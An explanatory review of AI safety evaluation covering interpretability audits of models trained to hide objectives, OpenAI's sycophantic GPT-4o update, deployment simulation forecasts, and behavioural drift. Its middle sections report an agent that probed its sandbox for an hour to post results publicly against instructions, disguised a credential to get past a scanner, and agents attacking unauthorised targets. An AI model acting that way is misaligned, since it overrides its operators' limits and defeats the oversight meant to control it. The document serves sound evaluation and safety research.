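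He argues that checking a finished model for deception may be harder than training a model that is not deceptive to begin with, because the evaluator is competing against a capable adversary that is trying to avoid detection. He also worries that if regulators and companies define safety by outside testing of outputs, developers will have little reason to do more. He would have evaluators also ask whether the developer can explain what sort of model it got and why. This requirement would become stricter as models become more capable, and developers could meet it by any method, including interpretability.

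Amodei, who heads Anthropic, similarly argues that developers who could look inside a model might be able to block jailbreaks systematically. At present, he says, people can learn that a jailbreak exists only by finding one.

The difficulty with Hubinger's proposal, as he says himself, is that nobody knows how to demonstrate understanding. He considers three existing approaches and finds problems with each:

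- Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by altering the parts of the model that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Someone could pass by claiming that every part is relevant to everything.
- In an auditing game, investigators search for a behaviour that someone has planted in a model. This measures how good their tools are, and leaves open how well anyone understands the next model.
- A developer could try to predict how the model will behave in new situations. But it might predict well without understanding, for example by training a similar model and watching what that one does. Success on ordinary tasks also may not carry over to the rare situation in which a deceptive model would act.

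In a later comment, he suggested that if AI develops slowly enough, a more modest standard would be to require developers to explain each failure after it happens.

### Doubts at Google DeepMind

Two years later, several researchers publicly lowered their expectations. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in users' requests, especially requests unlike those in the training data. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which need much less compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

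In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) similarly found that simpler methods did about as well as SAEs at finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, tasks SAEs had at first seemed good at. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

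The comparison with probes is a little unfair to SAEs, because a probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, while an SAE might reveal something nobody was looking for. The 9% result is more worrying for evaluators, because if an SAE misses most of what a model represents, not finding a deception feature is poor evidence that the model is not deceptive.

Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team but wrote in a personal capacity, extended these doubts to the whole field in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). He argued that interpretability methods make errors and that researchers usually have no known right answer to check them against. Researchers also have great difficulty proving that something is absent from a model. He wants developers to combine several imperfect methods, including interpretability, rather than rely on outputs instead, since a sufficiently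 intelligent system could get round tests of its outputs as well. Introducing his interview with Nanda on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin described the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes".

A commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argued that even if researchers found signs of deception in a model's activations, they might not be able to convince anyone else without an example of deceptive behaviour.

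Hubinger and Nanda both expect output tests to fail against a model that is good at deceiving, and both want to keep using them alongside other methods. They disagree about whether our understanding of a model's internals could ever be good enough to serve as a guarantee. No experiment can settle that yet, but researchers can measure how much today's interpretability tools add to an investigation of a particular model.

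### Audits of models with planted behaviours

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of whether investigators could uncover a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its replies during training, and to conceal this. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's outputs and searches of its training data. They had access to both the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth team had access to neither, so the test cannot show how much the internals alone contributed.

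People cannot repeat the game once they know the answer, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One copy flatters every user, another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

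Four models were trained to show each behaviour, 56 in all. Two learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from 40,000 invented documents that described it. In each pair, one model was trained lightly against confessing and the other more strongly, with explicit penalties for confessions. All 56 still showed their behaviour but rarely admitted it.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run it questioned one model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The run succeeded if a judge model found any guess correct. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and set of tools.

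The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with plain chat. Three other techniques also used only the model's outputs. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. With a prefill, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply. None of these helped until an auxiliary model generated varied prompts for the investigator to use with them.

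| What the investigator had besides chat | Access | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Outputs | 35.5% |
| Text completion, prefills or user sampling alone | Outputs | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | Outputs | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | Outputs | 53.2% |
| Prefills with generated prompts | Outputs | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | Outputs | 30.9% |
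| Steering towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

The effect of the internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five: two kinds of steering, SAEs, activation oracles and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. On models that had learned from documents and had the lighter concealment training, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same concealment training, they made almost no difference. On both kinds of model with the stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by three to four points.

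The best output-only tool also depended on how the model was trained. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the models trained on documents, perhaps because those models had learned the behaviour from raw text. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Testing only the easiest models would have made internal tools look much more promising.

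Some failures came from how the investigator used a tool. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE correctly surfaced features about competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles. Steering towards honesty made some models confess to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on them. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the same evidence.

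Tools with poor average results sometimes made a large difference on a particular model. On one of the easier models, which opposes AI regulation when a specific law comes up, the investigator succeeded in one of 16 runs with plain chat, eight with the SAE, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of two output-only tools. For the model that favours Anthropic researchers, none of the internal tools helped, but user sampling did. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to try next.

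The results for Petri, the auditing tool that invents its own scenarios, show most clearly how an average can conceal such differences. Given summaries of Petri audits, the investigator succeeded in 41 of 64 runs at identifying the model that defers to users who are wrong, compared with 17 using plain chat. For the model that withholds information to protect animals, it succeeded in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 using plain chat. The methods look equivalent in total, with 78 successes for Petri and 77 for plain chat. An auditor who could use the better method for each behaviour would have succeeded 101 times.

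Having more information caused part of the loss. Investigators who read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with plain chat, and many of their questions followed up Petri's suggestions. Running the two investigations separately and then combining the results should avoid this.

The success rates are more useful for comparing tools than for predicting how a real audit would go. An investigator with ten guesses gets full credit if one is correct. An auditor of a commercial model would have to follow up all ten without knowing whether any was right.

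### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find by reading a model's activations. Narrow training changes a small part of what a model represents, and the planted idea can show up in activations where nothing in the conversation would explain it. For example, researchers have trained models to keep a secret word. Searching the activations just before such a model replies for a concept absent from the conversation often reveals the word.

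Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested internal tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They ran open models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI agent pick out unexpected behaviour and search for its cause by editing the prompt. In 26 of 30 replies, for instance, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers a short piece of code would return. The code's two parameters were named `max` and `min` but did not work as a maximum and a minimum. After the agent renamed them `a` and `b`, the model made the mistake in one of 30 replies.

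From such experiments the researchers collected 1,294 claims about Gemma, each stating that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. About half were true. An AI predictor read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, either from the conversation alone or with up to five uses of an internal tool. The scores are AUROCs, so guessing would give 0.5:

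| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. Allowing more tool uses made no difference, nor did having another model spend a night improving the instructions. The finding is more credible because all four authors had helped to develop activation oracles and had no obvious reason to want them to fail.

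The tools often described both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but almost never the connection between them. When the edit did matter, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in three of 479 cases. The descriptions sometimes misled the predictor. When a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch without naming a channel, Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

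This experiment resembles the prediction test that Hubinger considered in 2023, and it supports his objection. A predictor without access to the model's internals scored about 0.8, so good prediction did not require understanding the mechanism.

Asking models about themselves did not reveal their internal workings either. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and both improved greatly. But each predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same data, so there was no evidence that either used information about its own workings that the other lacked.

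Defenders of these tools often say they are better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour and asked for their five best guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The autoencoder's suggestions were less surprising than they had seemed, although four cases are very few and a cause may be easier to describe fairly once someone knows it.

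The study has two important limits. The predictors could read activations but not steer the model, because steering would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. Every behaviour also had a cause that someone could remove by editing the prompt, and an evaluator doesn't need interpretability in such cases. The tools would be most valuable where no edit isolates the cause, as when a model may have silently recognised a test. Anthropic has used them this way in its system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, but it could not independently check most of the readings and hedged them accordingly.

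## What has real use revealed that tests before release missed?

OpenAI has described two cases in which a model passed the company's tests and then misbehaved once people used it. In the first, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. In the second, an agent built to work alone for long periods got round restrictions that had stopped earlier models. OpenAI chose what to disclose, but both accounts describe its mistakes in some detail.

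### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company checked an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

OpenAI then checked the combined model in several ways. Fixed test sets measured mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. Safety evaluations tested mainly for harm that a malicious user could do. Experts talked to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used it.

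The fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. The company had to decide whether a few testers' unease outweighed the good results, and it chose to release the model.

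The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI says its A/B tests lacked the right signals. There may have been a more basic problem, because users' ratings were now part of both what the training rewarded and what the A/B test measured. A model that has learned to please people in the moment will do well on such a test whether or not its advice is good. With more users, OpenAI would only have measured the same approval more precisely.

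A behavioural evaluation of sycophancy could probably have caught the problem if it had tested both the old and new versions in situations where a user wants approval for something unwise. Many of the situations would have had to be personal, since a trivial question, such as what to name a cat, may not reveal that a model encourages anger. OpenAI admits that it had not focused on how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, so some of the tests would have had to run on the deployed system with memory switched on. Someone would also have had to decide in advance how large an increase in sycophancy should stop the release, because OpenAI overruled a warning from its testers.

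The other methods were less suited to this failure. Capability benchmarks would have missed it, because a model can become more flattering without getting worse at mathematics or coding. OpenAI's safety testing concentrated on malicious users, but here ordinary users were at risk. A sycophancy direction like those Chen and colleagues use might have shown a shift between the two versions, but OpenAI would still have needed to read replies to find out how much users would notice.

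After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and to announce even small updates. It had not announced the withdrawn update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes gave too little detail about what had changed. An outside researcher would have had to work out from the replies that the model was different.

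### An agent that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that can work on hard problems for very long periods without supervision. It had already disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI gave it to a limited group inside the company and monitored what it did.

An agent normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment cut off from other systems. When a sandbox blocked earlier models, they stopped and reported back to the user. The new model often kept trying. In one evaluation it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to post them on a public site. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour looking for a weakness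 in the sandbox before it found one and published its entry. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and later used it.

Repeated attempts can make a rare failure common, just as they raise the success rate of a jailbreak. If each independent attempt to get past a restriction has a 1% chance of success, a model that stops after five attempts gets through in about 5% of cases, and one that makes 200 attempts gets through in about 87%. The two models might look identical in a ten-minute test.

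In another task, the model noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions to its problem and tried to get them. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. It wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A safeguard that judges one action at a time can miss this because each step may look acceptable, even though the intention is obvious to anyone who reads the whole run.

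OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better on long tasks, and built a monitor that follows the entire run and can pause it. It then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and reran them with the new safeguards. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no numbers. One action it rated as low severity was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop. The command did no damage only because it timed out, and a stricter reviewer might have rated it higher. The model also did not always repeat its original behaviour in the reruns, so a rerun without an incident doesn't prove that the safeguards prevented one.

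Red teaming or behavioural evaluation could have found both failures before employees used the model. The evaluators would have needed tasks lasting hours, obstacles, a sandbox with realistic weaknesses, and a judge that read whole runs. A red team that only wrote malicious prompts would have missed the failures, because neither involved an attacker. Large samples of long tasks also take a lot of agent time. If each run lasts ten hours, the 300 clean runs needed to put an upper bound of about 1% on a failure rate take 3,000 hours. Evaluators didn't need interpretability in the credential case because the model wrote down its intentions, but they might need it for a model that didn't write them down.

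### Tests built from incidents

OpenAI says that when it improved the model on tests derived from real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* offers some support from a study of whether models respect warnings. Models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models, but the rates at which they respected warnings differed between the test and real use. Models that reasoned a lot about how they would be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. This surprised OpenAI, since one might expect a model to behave best when it thinks it is being tested.

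A test based on one incident may also reveal little about other situations. During a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI then built a test that places a tempting but unauthorised target next to an extremely hard hacking problem. With maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the unauthorised target in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

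AISI tested Astra on different hacking challenges, in which a simulated internet connection appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly prohibited internet use, it did so in two of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected its actions. Even so, relying only on OpenAI's result of zero would have led to too much confidence in Astra's restraint.

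### Replaying past conversations

Both cases involved situations that the test designers had not included. OpenAI has since developed a method, Deployment Simulation, that takes its situations from past use instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
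2. Have the candidate model, the one awaiting release, write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have a judge model check each reply for a fixed list of known misbehaviours. The share of replies it flags is the forecast for real use.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the result with the forecast.

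If the judge flags K of N replies, the forecast is

(K + ½) / (N + 1).

Adding half to the count of flagged replies prevents a forecast of zero when the judge flags nothing. With three flagged replies in 100,000, the forecast is about 3.5 per 100,000.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the "Thinking" versions of four successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, looked for 20 misbehaviours. Eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

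The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and first looked at the real rates the next day. The forecasts in the main results were therefore fixed before anyone on the team knew the outcome, but not entirely before release.

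### How accurate were the forecasts?

In the most widely repeated result, Deployment Simulation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts, a benchmark OpenAI builds from real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The cases come from three releases and include only categories of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. When smaller changes are included, Deployment Simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

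The two methods differed on only five of the 13 predictions, and simulation was right on all five. Three of the five were about extremism, where no model gave an unsafe reply on the Challenging Prompts benchmark, so it could not be used to predict a direction. Without extremism, simulation was right on nine of ten predictions and Challenging Prompts on seven, so simulation still did better, but on a small number of cases.

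Forecasting the actual rate is harder. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast was about 7 or 15. Some were much worse. These six GPT-5.4 forecasts, three good and three poor, are in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
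| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools would have been valuable before release, since it predicted the rate would triple. For the last three misbehaviours, OpenAI would have done better to assume that the rates would stay the same.

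Over all 20 categories, the simulation's average score was no better than that of simply assuming no change (p = 0.66), though its forecast was closer in 11 of them. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues emphasise the first group because large changes matter most to a decision about release. But nobody knows beforehand which categories will change a lot, and an assumption of no change is bound to do badly in those that do.

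The statistical comparison also changed as the researchers corrected two errors that had favoured simulation. The forecasts registered in April gave GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and another mistake had weakened Challenging Prompts. With both errors fixed, simulation still beat Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers made the corrections after seeing the outcomes and say this result should not count as confirmation.

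To find out why forecasts failed, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. Because the replays used the same conversations as real use, any large gap between replayed and real rates had to come from the simulation. Most of the biggest errors came from there. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, instead of 21 for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replays and the software that ran ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed it.

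Later results are consistent with an improvement. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), replays of GPT-5.5's own conversations gave rates that differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. OpenAI now also compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that errors common to both partly cancel. However, it could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, the first release after the study, because it had since changed the simulation too much.

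### Calculator hacking

Checking for a fixed list of 20 misbehaviours can't reveal a new one, so the method relies on the audit in the third step to find new ones. OpenAI knows of one significant new form of misalignment in ChatGPT during the study period. GPT-5.1 had learned to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had carried out a search, which the researchers call calculator hacking. They found it when they audited a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, so the same audit would have exposed it before the actual release.

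This is encouraging, but it is a single retrospective success with a fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers looked for new misbehaviours in about 700,000 real conversations and found none. They conclude that no new type occurred in more than about three conversations per 100,000, a rate that would have produced about 20 cases in the sample. The conclusion assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times, which one success cannot establish.

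### Do models recognise a replay?

A replay consists largely of real use, so a model should be less likely to identify it as a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of ordinary tests. It often identified the ordinary tests by their format, such as exam-style questions, so the close match between replays and real conversations is more informative than the gap between replays and tests.

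In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 similarly mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.007% of replays and 0.018% of real conversations, but in 26.8% of tests for scheming. In a forum discussion of the work, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter says that models become suspicious when a tool fails or a file has changed since they last looked at it. This also happens in real use.

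Newer models recognise replays of agent work more often than older ones. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original work, done by several models, was 0.76%. GPT-6.2 Astra has since shown more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

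Astra also received fewer flags for serious misbehaviour in these replays, 34 compared with 73 for Sol. To check whether awareness could explain the difference, OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced a suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. Spoken awareness is therefore an unlikely explanation, though Astra may have recognised some of the tasks without saying so.

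### Agents and simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent reads files, runs programs and sends requests to other systems. The files may have changed since the original run. If the candidate model acted on live systems, it might cause the damage the simulation is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses.

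Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. The simulating model could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of some online services. A judge model then saw pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly in 11.6% of pairs at first and in 49.5% when the simulator had all the aids, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the error rate on later simulations was about 42%, so a stronger judge could still find some differences.

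Some evidence supports the agent forecasts. Before GPT-5.6 Sol's release, a simulation predicted that it would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the model. It warns that neither result directly measures what outside customers would experience, because employees use the model differently.

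### Whose conversations, and which harms?

Privacy rules limit which conversations OpenAI can replay. The ChatGPT study used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models, and software first removed identifying information. The study left out temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, all traffic from companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. If the travel company's assistant ran on an OpenAI model, none of its customers' conversations would be in the sample. People who opt out of data sharing may use ChatGPT for more sensitive matters than those who don't, in which case the forecasts would be least reliable for the conversations where mistakes do most harm.

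Simulation can miss rare harms even in the kinds of conversation it samples. OpenAI says it cannot expect to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disaster occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Red teamers can look for such failures directly, so OpenAI presents simulation as a complement to red teaming.

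The method also misses new kinds of use, because its conversations come from people who were using the previous model. If a new model can work for days, people will give it tasks that nobody gave its predecessor. Because the method generates only the next reply, it can't show how users would respond or how the conversation would develop. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

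Deployment Simulation might have caught the GPT-4o update. It would have supplied the personal conversations that OpenAI's tests lacked, and users' approval would not have affected the result. But the judge checks for 20 listed misbehaviours. These include encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusions, but not flattery in general. If the update increased those two behaviours enough, their measured rates would probably have risen. Otherwise, OpenAI would have had to rely on the audit for new behaviours.

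Monitoring real use avoids some of these gaps because it covers whatever people do with the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, including every internal use that involves tools. This reduces customers' privacy, because software has to read what their agents are doing. A monitor also detects a failure only after it has begun, so it prevents harm only if it can stop the agent in time. Monitoring works best when the model's written reasoning reveals what the model is trying to do, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

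### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders have no access to developers' records of real use. They can test a product repeatedly, but for evidence from other people's use they depend mostly on what the developer publishes. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing unexpected behaviour, together with six reports from the previous six months. Six reports can alert outsiders to a type of failure, but they are too few to show how often failures happen.

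An outsider can, however, replay conversations that are already public. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

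Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. They call the forecasts "surprisingly accurate", which is fair given how old the conversations are. The spread was still wide, with 95% of the forecasts within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is precise enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not for a company to find out whether an update has doubled a failure rate. WildChat did bring out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use, even though no model in the original conversations could have shown it.

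The forecasts were worst for the six categories of misbehaviour most connected with agent work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat contains little that resembles agent work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

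Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading without it. The average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose much more for concealed uncertainty, presumably because a judge who sees only a confident answer can't tell that the model had doubts.

Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies, which private records do not. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, which generates its own high-stakes scenarios. The WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

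The paper does not settle why the two rankings agree. Everyday chats may reveal a general tendency that also shows up in extreme situations. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals, in which case neither ranking reveals much about rare, serious misbehaviour. Newer models also tended to do better on both measures, which could produce much of the agreement. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order of the 15 models, but o3 is an OpenAI model too.

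## What does repeated testing over months reveal?

Outsiders who can't see a developer's records can still ask its product the same questions every week and compare the replies. If the replies change by more than chance would explain, the product has probably changed, whether or not the developer announced it.

### Why a product changes after its tests

A provider can change a product without changing the model's weights. It can edit the instructions, add a filter or a tool, turn on memory, or change a default setting.

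Some changes in a model's behaviour are accidental. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, while customers were still calling the model by the same name. Routing errors affected up to 16% of requests, and another fault put stray characters into replies.

At other times the provider replaces the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that since 8 October 2026 Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

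Further training can also change behaviour that nobody meant to alter. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay on early claims that GPT-4 had declined, explains why behaviour changes more readily than capability. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which developers don't repeat because it takes months for the largest models. They regularly fine-tune the finished model instead because this is much cheaper, and fine-tuning can bring out some capabilities and suppress others. The emergent misalignment that Nghiem and colleagues tried to detect is an extreme case of an unintended change.

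Users often can't tell when an AI system has changed. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of how people reacted when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, covered only 48 hours of social media posts because OpenAI could change GPT-5 without a version number that outsiders could check. Posts from later weeks might have been about a different system.

### Three kinds of comparison

Suppose the travel company wants to know whether its assistant is changing. It could test the assistant every month as customers use it. This would pick up changes from any source, but the company would then have to work out what caused them.

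The company could instead compare the model version it rents now with the provider's next one, using the same instructions and tools for both. Any difference beyond chance would then come from the versions, and the company could decide whether to switch while its customers were still using the current one.

Finally, it could rent a dated version, which the provider offers as a fixed snapshot, and test that version on different days. If the results vary more than chance would explain, the provider has changed something around the weights, such as the serving software or a filter, or has replaced the weights.

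### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI offered side by side. Chishti and colleagues therefore misdescribe one of the results when they cite it as a decline "without any version change".

In the best-known result, from the first version of the paper, GPT-4 had to classify 500 numbers as prime or not prime. It was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

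*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reports a further test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. In most cases neither version checked for divisors, even when it wrote out what looked like a check. The essay concluded that the way GPT-4 tended to answer had changed, and that the paper it examined offered no evidence of lost ability.

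Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers in their revised paper. GPT-4's accuracy at telling primes from composites still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 continued to call nearly every number composite, which gives about 50% accuracy on a set that is half primes and half composites.

The 84.0% for March seems to contradict the essay's conclusion that all four models were equally bad. The choice of composite numbers may explain much of the difference. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The essay's set excluded every number with a prime factor below 30. A model that recognises even numbers and calls everything else prime would score about 78% on the revised test, but would misclassify every composite in the essay's set.

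The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning. When asked to think step by step, the March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version wrote about four. Without that request, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the 33-point gap came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to the instruction.

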